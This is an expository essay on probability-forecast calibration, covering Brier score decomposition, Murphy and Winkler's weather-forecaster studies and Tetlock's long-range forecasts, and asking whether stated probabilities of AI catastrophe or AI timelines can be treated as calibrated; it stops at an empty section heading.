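# Weather forecasters' calibration and the limits of AI risk forecasting

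## What it means for a forecaster to be calibrated

A weather forecaster may say "30% chance of rain" hundreds of times a year, and anyone with a rain gauge can count how often it rained after those forecasts. We can't yet do the same for a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, because that is a single forecast about one event whose outcome isn't known.

Counting outcomes tests a forecaster's calibration, which is the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. In the 1970s and 1980s, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler showed that US weather forecasters' chances of rain closely matched the observed frequencies. Writers on AI often compare that result with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Calibration measures less than people tend to assume,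 which is the first limit on what the comparison can show.

### Reading a calibration diagram

The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, give the usual definition. Take all the days on which a forecaster stated the probability x, and work out the share of those days on which it rained. If that share equals x for every value of x the forecaster uses, the forecaster is well calibrated, and a listener can take the stated numbers at face value. (Meteorologists call this property reliability.)

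A calibration diagram plots the same comparison, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis, the observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point for each probability the forecaster used. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecaster said it would. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, give a clear example from The Weather Channel, a US television and web service. It gave a 20% chance of same-day precipitation 4,930 times in their sample, and precipitation followed only 5.5% of the time.

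Their diagram also has a horizontal line at the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall (18% for those same-day forecasts). If all of a forecaster's points lie on this line, rain was equally likely whatever the forecaster said. Forecasts do better than stating the base rate every day if their point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line, and worse if it is closer to the horizontal line. The point for The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts was 14.5 percentage points from the diagonal and 12.5 from the horizontal line, so viewers would have done slightly better with the base rate on those days.

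When forecasters use many different probabilities, the analyst has to group them to draw a reliability diagram, and the diagram can change with the grouping. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents an algorithm that removes this choice by pooling neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

### The Brier score and its three parts

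The most common single number for the quality of probability forecasts comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between them over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses a version that adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

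Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by stating something other than what they believed to get a better score. Using the squared gap as the penalty removes that incentive. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and says x. The expected penalty is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (x − q)². The first term doesn't depend on x, and the second is smallest when x = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

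In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, slightly adapted, let the forecaster state the value pₖ on nₖ occasions, let fₖ be the share of those occasions on which it rained, and let b be the base rate. Then:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separates occasions when rain is likely from those when it is not, and is subtracted because more of it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is largest where rain falls half the time and close to zero in a desert, so comparing raw Brier scores from different climates tells you little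 about the forecasters.

Three forecasters each give a chance of rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. A says 30% every day. B says 10% on 60 days, 6 of which are rainy, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which are rainy. C divides the days the same way as B but says 0% instead of 10% and 80% instead of 60%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
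| A: 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C: 0% or 80% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is a much better forecaster. C is overconfident in both directions and still beats A. Siegert's derivation of the formula shows why. Correcting C's probabilities to match the observed frequencies gives B's forecasts, so C's miscalibration is the difference between their scores, 0.172 − 0.15 = 0.022. Removing B's distinctions between days gives A's forecasts, so the resolution that B and C share is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. C beats A because its miscalibration worsens its score by less than its resolution improves it.

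Calibration is therefore different from both accuracy and usefulness. A never forecasts more than a 30% chance of rain, so A is no help to someone who will move a party indoors whenever rain is more likely than not. C helps that person as much as B does. But C's errors matter a great deal to someone who should take precautions at a 5% risk, because it rains on 6 of the 60 days when C says 0%. C also beats A on the Brier score but not on the logarithmic score, another proper score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. That penalty is infinite if it rains even once after a 0% forecast. Giving 0% to something that then happens is probably the more worrying kind of error for rare disasters, and the Brier score penalises it far less.

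Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, two forecast-verification specialists, point out that statistical correction can remove miscalibration but cannot add resolution. A listener who knows C's record can hear "0%" as 10% and "80%" as 60%, but relabelling A's forecasts cannot turn them into B's. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that the correction also works as the forecasts come in. They show that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that got the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the original forecaster's miscalibration. Both corrections require a record of past outcomes.

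A 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather does, by following a suitable randomised procedure. Foster and Hart, who discuss the theorem, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same point. A good calibration record is still worth having, but without some evidence of resolution it doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything.

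### How many forecasts a test needs

Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts and their outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain just once, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%, and neither result shows that 30% was wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Calibration also depends on which days are counted, so a forecaster with a good overall record can have a bad one on the questions somebody cares about. A is perfectly calibrated over the 100 days, but on the 40 days when B said 60%, A said 30% and it rained 60% of the time. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the British statistician Dawid discusses a much more demanding standard, under which the stated probabilities should match the frequencies in any subset of days that a tester could have picked before seeing the outcomes.

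As for the size of the set, Bickel and Kim use a standard formula for the play of chance. If the true rate is f, the observed frequency over N independent cases will fall within

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

about 99% of the time. For a 30% forecast issued 40 times, that range runs from 11% to 49%, so a true rate of 50% would have a fair chance of showing up. For a 1% forecast issued 100 times, the range reaches up to 3.6%, and a true rate of 2% is invisible. Indeed, 100 such cases will contain no event at all 37% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and 13% of the time if it is 2%.

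Suppose a tester accepts a false alarm one time in twenty and wants to detect a wrong rate four times in five. The tester then needs about 44 cases to tell 30% from 50%, but about 980 to tell 1% from 2%, because each case provides very little information when events are rare. Even in a thousand cases, a 1% rate means about ten events and a 2% rate about twenty, and luck alone typically moves those counts by three or four.

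The cases also have to be independent. If a thousand people each give the same event a 1% chance, their forecasts count as one case, and rain forecasts for neighbouring towns on the same afternoon count as not much more than one.

### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A "10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century" still has a meaning. Dawid follows the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in treating a probability as a degree of belief, defined by the bets the believer would consider fair. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10% thinks 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The same goes for a rain forecast. Dawid doubts that there is any "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday for the forecaster to estimate. On this view, weather and catastrophe forecasters make the same kind of claim, but only weather forecasters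 have a record to check.

Degrees of belief can be criticized before the outcome is known, because they have to be consistent with each other. De Finetti called this requirement coherence. It means that a person should not regard as fair any combination of bets that is certain to lose. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who put the chance of a Democratic win in the 2024 US presidential election at 60% and the chance of a Republican win at 60%. This forecaster would consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if a given party wins, but buying a bet on each party would cost $1.20 and pay at most $1.

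One argument for coherence doesn't involve betting. In a two-candidate election, forecasts of 50% and 50% get a better Brier score than 60% and 60% whoever wins, because the squared gaps add up to 0.50 instead of 0.52. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves a general theorem, for every kind of proper score, that links coherence to the absence of any rival set of forecasts that is sure to score better.

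Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one by 2060 has made a mistake that we can see now, because any catastrophe by 2060 is also one by 2100. Such coherence checks have some practical value. Paleka and Sudhir found that language models' consistency across related questions correlated with their later Brier scores. But the checks constrain how a person's probabilities relate to each other and put almost no limit on how high or low they are. One person can coherently put the risk at 1% and another at 90%. Each will have a Brier score on that question when the century ends, but a single score can't separate judgment from luck.

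Philosophers disagree about how much calibration adds to coherence. *Calibration* (van Fraassen, 1983) treats it as a foundation and offers a justification of personal probability in terms of frequencies. Dawid, by contrast, proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it, so Dawid took the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence.

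In 1985 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used the same result to argue against calibration. If every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, then expecting to be calibrated gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. This seems right about forecasters judging themselves in advance. It has much less force for an outsider looking at a finished record, who need not share the forecaster's confidence.

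Seidenfeld's other, more practical complaint is that judging people by calibration over a short run encourages them to misreport. Say a forecaster has stated 30% on nine days, two of them rainy, and is 90% sure of rain on the tenth. Saying 30% again will probably bring the record to three rainy days in ten, a perfect match. Saying 90% starts a new group of one day, where the frequency can only be 0% or 100%. The expected miscalibration over the ten days is 0.001 for the dishonest forecast of 30% and 0.014 for the honest forecast of 90%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds a similar flaw in all earlier measures of calibration, on which constantly stating the base rate does at least as well as forecasting honestly, and proposes a measure without it. The Brier score also avoids the problem, since its expected penalty on the tenth day is 0.45 for saying 30% and 0.09 for saying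 90%.

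## How well US weather forecasters were calibrated, and why

In 1965 the National Weather Service began adding a probability of precipitation to its public forecasts nationwide. A few cities already had rain probabilities. According to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), the Travelers Weather Service had issued them in Hartford, Connecticut, since 1955, and the National Weather Service had started in Los Angeles in 1956 and in San Francisco in 1957.

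The probability of precipitation is the chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given point, in practice the official rain gauge, within a set period. In the offices that Murphy and Winkler studied, a forecaster on the midnight shift gave probabilities for "today", "tonight" and "tomorrow". Each period lasted 12 hours, so the last outcome was known within about a day and a half.

By the early 1970s, one of the inputs forecasters used was a calculated probability of precipitation. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes how a computer model of the atmosphere predicted quantities such as relative humidity, and a statistical procedure calculated how often precipitation occurred when the model predicted, say, 80% humidity. Forecasters used their judgement to combine this probability with their other information, and they differed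 in how much weight they gave each source.

When Murphy and Winkler wrote *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973), psychologists mostly studied probability judgement with simple, artificial laboratory tasks. Murphy and Winkler saw forecast offices as a better setting, because meteorology was apparently still the only field that regularly issued probability forecasts to the public.

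### What Murphy and Winkler found

The forecasters didn't all agree on what they were forecasting. For a 1972 survey, Murphy and Winkler sent out 1,015 questionnaires and got 689 back (*Probability Forecasts*, 1974). Only 40% of those who answered preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the forecast area and 15% preferred the share of the area they expected to get wet. About half said their impressions of how the public read the forecasts affected the numbers they gave, pushing some towards a plain yes or no and others towards the base rate.

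Murphy and Winkler also ran experiments in four forecast offices in the winter of 1972–73. In Denver, four forecasters gave ranges for the day's high and low temperatures. Two of them gave ranges with fixed probabilities of 50% and 75%. Each named a temperature that the actual value was equally likely to fall above or below, then divided the upper and lower halves at equal odds in the same way until they had both ranges. The other two used ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their middle estimate, and stated the chance that the temperature would fall inside each one.

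In St. Louis, 14 forecasters made 771 sets of rain forecasts. Each set included the chance of rain at each of five named gauges, and the forecasters were used to making point forecasts like these. It also included the chance of rain at at least one of 20 gauges across the metropolitan area, which they did not normally forecast.

| Forecast | Average stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
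| Denver, 50% temperature ranges | 50% | 45% |
| Denver, 75% temperature ranges | 75% | 73% |
| Denver, ranges 5°F wide | 60% | 46% |
| Denver, ranges 9°F wide | 80% | 66% |
| St. Louis, rain at a named gauge | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| St. Louis, rain somewhere in the area | 24.0% | 33.2% |

In a sample of 132 fixed-probability forecasts, a true rate of 50% would quite often show up as 45%. The 14-point gaps for the 122 fixed-width forecasts are too large to be chance. The two forecasters who made them were overconfident even when they claimed certainty, as they gave 100% to thirteen of the 9°F ranges and one of those missed. But only two people used each method, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the method or the people made the difference.

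Forecasts can match the frequency of rain on average and still be poorly calibrated, because errors at high and low probabilities can cancel out. Winkler and Murphy plotted the St. Louis forecasts for named gauges on a calibration diagram, and the points lay close to the diagonal, which means that rain occurred about as often as forecast at each probability level. It rained slightly less often than forecast at low probabilities and slightly more often at high ones, so the forecasters were mildly underconfident.

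The same forecasters gave probabilities of rain somewhere in the area that were far too low. On 59 occasions, a forecaster gave a lower probability for the area than for one of the gauges inside it, which is incoherent.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler used the weather service's routine forecasts and experiments to conclude that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature. The forecasts also had resolution. According to Bickel and Kim, the 1977 paper found that the weather service's forecasts had a Brier score about 31% better than that of the base rate, averaged over all lead times (how far ahead the forecasts were made).

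In their review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), Murphy and Winkler call meteorology unique among fields that use probability forecasts because it had very large sets of forecasts that had been evaluated in detail. They had noted earlier that even Denver's overconfident pair did better than the participants in many experiments outside meteorology. They attributed this to the forecasters' knowledge of their subject, since most of the participants in those experiments were not experts in what they were judging.

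### Later checks on larger samples

More recent evidence covers many more forecasts and shows somewhat worse calibration. Bickel and Kim collected about 169,000 forecasts that The Weather Channel issued for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Its same-day probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but its low probabilities were too high, apparently because of the editing software. When the channel's forecasters changed a description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", the software adjusted the probability to match. It appears to have treated all probabilities below 30% as roughly equally dry.

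Forecasters know less at longer lead times, but they can stay calibrated by keeping their forecasts closer to the base rate. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, found roughly this pattern for lead times of up to about six days. Resolution fell at longer lead times, but miscalibration changed little. Their sample has almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010.

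Beyond six days, both companies' forecasts were poor. Human forecasters at The Weather Channel rarely edited its forecasts at that range, so these show the quality of the machine guidance alone. In the earlier sample, about 40% of its eight- and nine-day forecasts gave the chance of rain as either 0% or 60%. Rain followed the nine-day forecasts between 12% and 32% of the time, depending on the stated probability. Viewers would have done better with the base rate. CustomWeather's chief executive told Bickel and colleagues that the data for those longer ranges contained no real probabilities, so the company had derived them from predicted rainfall totals.

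The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Only 95 of its 16,815 eight-day forecasts in the earlier sample were 50%, while 4,082 were 60%. It rained on only about 22% of occasions, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual, but the company believed viewers would take it to mean that the forecasters didn't know. The company avoided 50% for commercial reasons, and could have stopped doing so without learning anything new about the weather.

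The National Weather Service's own probabilities were too low on average. Its three-day forecasts for April to September averaged 15.8%, and precipitation followed 21.9% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because the service's web page left out chances of 0% and most chances of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%.

Most of the service's probabilities also failed Bickel and colleagues' test of calibration. Of its one-day forecasts for those months, only the 10% and 90% forecasts passed. But even small errors could fail the test, because it used about half a million forecasts from each provider for each day of lead time. If a forecaster says 40% on just 10,000 occasions, the test rejects any observed frequency more than 1.3 percentage points away from 40%. The size of the errors matters more. In the service's warm-season forecasts, resolution improved the Brier score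 about ten times as much as miscalibration worsened it. Adding 5 percentage points to the one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have removed some of the error, as would be expected if forecasters had been rounding down to the nearest 10%.

On the whole, then, the early result holds up for short-range rain forecasts, as long as "well calibrated" means within several percentage points.

### Rare events and a shifting climate

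Meteorologists have been less well calibrated on other kinds of forecast. In an experiment that Murphy and Winkler published in 1982, severe-storm forecasters tended to give probabilities for tornadoes that were too high. This could be because tornadoes are much rarer than rain, which gives forecasters far fewer cases to learn from, or because the forecasters weren't used to putting probabilities on tornadoes.

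Seasonal forecasts went wrong for a different reason. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked US government forecasts for up to about a year ahead. They gave the chances that a month or a three-month season would be cool, near normal or warm, and the chances that it would be dry, near normal or wet. The category boundaries were set so that each category covered a third of the years 1961–90.

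The average forecast probability for each category stayed close to one third, but the years 1995–98 were warmer and wetter than 1961–90. The forecasters missed this change in the base rate, so at every lead time, warm and wet seasons were more common than they had forecast. The temperature forecasts still had substantial resolution, meaning that warm seasons were more frequent when forecasters gave them a higher probability.

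These forecasters did learn the outcomes, but slowly and in a form they could learn little from. Each month they issued 2,856 probabilities for the cool and dry categories alone, covering 102 parts of the country and 14 overlapping periods. But a national map typically had three or fewer major features, so four years of forecasts provide far fewer independent cases than probabilities.

### Whether feedback explains the good results

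The most direct evidence that feedback helped weather forecasters comes from Zierikzee, in the Netherlands. Forecasters there began giving experimental probabilities for wind, visibility and precipitation in 1980, and in the first year these were much too high. They then received detailed feedback on their individual and collective records. Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan compared the two years and found that the second year's forecasts were clearly better calibrated.

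This is encouraging, but the design doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of experience. The forecasters already had a year of practice when they saw their records, and no comparison group practised without feedback. Murphy and Daan credited both feedback and experience. Feedback probably helped, because a table of past forecasts makes it obvious when a forecaster's numbers are consistently too high.

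The St. Louis results fit this account too. The forecasters were well calibrated on the forecasts they made for their jobs but badly calibrated on the area forecasts, which were closely related but which nobody normally checked. Repetition alone didn't fix this. Five of the forecasters made more than 100 sets of forecasts each, and the area forecasts were still 9 points too low on average. The forecasters probably had no running score to learn from, since even Murphy and Winkler didn't have the gauge readings when they wrote up their first analysis.

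A more mundane explanation is that many of the forecasters may not have thought about how a chance of rain "somewhere" differs from a chance of rain at a point. On 580 of the 771 occasions, the forecaster gave the same number for every question in the set. A few minutes of instruction on the difference might have fixed that without any feedback.

In Denver, the two forecasters who gave fixed-probability ranges were well calibrated after written instructions and some practice, even though the weather service didn't use that format for its public forecasts. So good calibration doesn't always require a record of scored forecasts in the same format. But *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that the four Denver forecasters had been forecasting for an average of 26 years, almost six of them with probabilities, so they had had plenty of time to learn how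 far their temperature forecasts usually missed. The overconfident forecasters had comparable experience, which suggests that years of seeing outcomes aren't enough for good calibration.

Statistical guidance is one possible explanation for the forecasters' calibration. Murphy and Winkler tested its influence in the other two offices, at Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle, where 15 forecasters wrote down a rain probability before and after seeing the guidance. When they changed their forecasts, they moved only about 20% of the way towards the guidance, and their scores hardly changed. The guidance alone scored slightly better than the forecasters at Great Falls and slightly worse at Seattle.

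The experiment probably understates how much guidance contributes. The forecasters saw it only after studying everything else, and the procedure did not yet handle local effects such as mountains well, which matter in both places. Guidance of this kind is also a form of feedback, since it comes from comparing a model's past output with the weather that followed. The forecaster gets that feedback through a formula instead of from memory.

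Knowing the base rate must help, but the short-range forecasters did more than repeat it. Denver's fixed-probability ranges were better calibrated and much narrower than ranges derived from past climate. In St. Louis, precipitation had fallen at the official gauge in 18.4% of comparable periods between 1950 and 1964. The rate was about 23% across the gauges in the winter of the experiment, and the forecasters' average followed the actual weather. They could see each storm coming, whereas the seasonal forecasters mostly couldn't and had to rely on an outdated base rate.

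The ease of predicting the atmosphere a day ahead mainly explains forecasters' resolution, which is their ability to tell wet days from dry ones, rather than their calibration. The results by lead time suggest that forecasters can lose much of this ability and remain about as well calibrated, provided that they become less confident. Calibration does seem to need some stability, so that what forecasters learned from past cases still applies to new ones.

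Research on calibration training gives a more specific reason to doubt that seeing outcomes is enough to make forecasters calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which neither telling people the right answer after each judgement nor using proper scoring rules improved their calibration. Most earlier training programmes combined instruction with feedback on each trainee's own record.

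The paper's own experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, 300 novices judged the chance that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They first made 100 judgements, learning the right answer after each one, then practised with predictions from an AI classifier, and finally took a test without help. One group saw only the classifier's yes-or-no labels, which were right 94% of the time, so seeing them was close to being told the answer. This group's calibration did not improve. Another group saw cautious probabilities from the same classifier, deliberately left unaltered. Its calibration improved, with the miscalibration part of its Brier score falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Because the participants were new to the task, the result may not apply to professionals with decades of practice.

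Forecasters learn little from single outcomes, probably because the useful information is in the tally of what happened after all the 30% forecasts, and someone has to keep that tally. Weather forecasters had such tallies early on. Murphy and Winkler refer to a 1967 memorandum by Lawrence Hughes, of the weather service's Central Region, on using the region's verification printout to improve rain probabilities.

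A tally of outcomes helps only if someone acts on it. The Weather Channel had access to all the outcomes it needed, and Bickel and Kim worked closely with one of its meteorologists on a paper that pointed out that it avoided forecasting 50%. Bickel and colleagues found that it still did so in the two years after that paper was ready.

Feedback from summarised records of many similar forecasts is therefore probably part of the explanation, but no study of weather forecasters isolates its effect. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a trainer often needs 100 or more judgements from one person to estimate that person's miscalibration before giving feedback on it. A forecaster who gives three rain probabilities per shift reaches 100 in only 34 shifts.

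## The argument that AI forecasts lack the feedback calibration needs

Nobody has a record of scored forecasts about AI catastrophes, and several writers have concluded that we shouldn't read stated AI risk probabilities as calibrated. Their argument has three premises:

1. Experts become calibrated where similar questions recur and the answers come quickly.
2. Forecasts of AI timelines (when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching people at most work) and of existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) get no such answers.
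3. Calibration learned on other questions doesn't carry over to these.

The conclusion is only that a listener has no good grounds for taking the stated probabilities at face value. It doesn't imply that they are too high or too low.

### Where experts do well

The premise about expertise comes from psychology. In the early 1990s, decision-making researchers mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognition researchers studied fields such as physics, and the two groups reached different conclusions about experts. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed the disagreement to the tasks. He found real expertise among livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some parts of their jobs and badly at others. Experts tended to do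 well at tasks that were repetitive and predictable, gave good feedback, and could be broken into parts.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition requires both an environment with valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. They agreed even though Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuition was excellent. An experienced nurse can sense that an infant is developing an infection because early signs exist and the nurse has seen many sick infants. A stock trader lacks valid cues because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

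The two conditions are connected because experience provides accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*. In some environments, people even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. The hunches kept coming true because the physician was spreading the disease.

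Weather research supports the emphasis on the task. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that accuracy differed much more between forecasting tasks than between forecasters, and that a task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts.

But Kahneman and Klein were writing about skill, which is different from calibration. As the longer-range rain forecasts showed, forecasters can stay calibrated about things they can't predict well, as long as they have a usable base rate and recognize how little they know beyond it. For an AI catastrophe, much of the disagreement is about the base rate itself.

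### Applying the research to AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared forecasting AI timelines with the features of tasks that suit experts. The only feature they found clearly in the forecasters' favour was that people expect and allow some errors. Most forecasters would get no feedback.

Researchers collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions put AI within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, contrary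 to a popular theory that predictions cluster around that time.

This is fairly good evidence that expertise didn't help much in predicting dates. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because a single date has no stated probability to compare with a frequency. A prediction that resembles past failures may also still come true. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2026 and 2035, and could still be right.

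Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the most recent full statement of the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, fact-checked and revised it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because AGI hasn't arrived, nobody can score forecasters on when it will. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether to put more trust in AI researchers, who lack expertise in forecasting, or in superforecasters (people picked out for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), who lack expertise in AI. They also warn that a forecaster who is calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated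 on long-term, vague ones. They cite no study for this, so it is best read as a sensible caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments need a justification sceptics could accept before imposing burdens on people, though they don't object to putting probabilities on unique events. One possible justification is a set of similar past cases, but they think we can learn nothing about losing control of a superintelligent AI from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Another is a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts, but AI has no equivalent. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a track record. They argue that this isn't enough, because we wouldn't believe a successful election forecaster who announced,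 without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

They also argue that track records can't reveal who overestimates rare events. In their example, forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A tester would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing F outscore G with the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score.

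These numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and luck in the two separate sets of events outweighs the small difference in skill. If F and G forecast the same events, and all of them had true probabilities below 1%, a little over a thousand would be enough with the logarithmic score. Gross overestimates would show up sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Finding similar cases is the harder problem, since nobody has 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to count.

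### Whether calibration requires quick answers

The premise about expertise describes one way to become calibrated, but the argument works only if there are almost no other ways. Evidence on this is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years, so most people argue from a few examples that suit their side.

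The psychologist Philip Tetlock has produced much of the existing evidence. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported on experts' forecasts of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, the experts averaged 12 years of experience and beat undergraduates, but barely did better than giving each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the problem was the environment, and that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible".

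In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues think that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and point out that the book had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. They provide such data from forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

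| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Borders, others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.092 |

A miscalibration of 0.002 means that the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by four or five percentage points. That is good calibration, and none of these forecasters could have learned it from a run of scored 25-year forecasts. The result counts against the idea that calibration always requires quick feedback.

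The study is weak evidence, though. Five of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year span had positive outcomes, but these came from three events (tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea), because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. The scores also pool all three time spans. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who believed the chance was 2% had to say 0%, and 65% of all the answers were 0%. The study therefore can't show whether people can tell 0.1% from 3%, a difference that matters for existential risk. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects that gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success, with 25-year base rates between 5% and 25%. In 1997 they also asked whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat over the next 100 years, which is a much closer match to existential risk, but that question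 may not be resolved until 2097.

How well forecasters predict at long range depends on the subject. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear questions, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, and other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

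They favour an explanation they credit to a commentator named Treisman, that some subjects have more regular causes than others. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for all sorts of local reasons. AI timelines may be somewhat like the nuclear case, because we can measure computing power and investment. The chance of an AI catastrophe seems more like border changes, because a catastrophe could happen in many ways and there is no agreement about which ones matter.

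### Whether skill carries over to new questions

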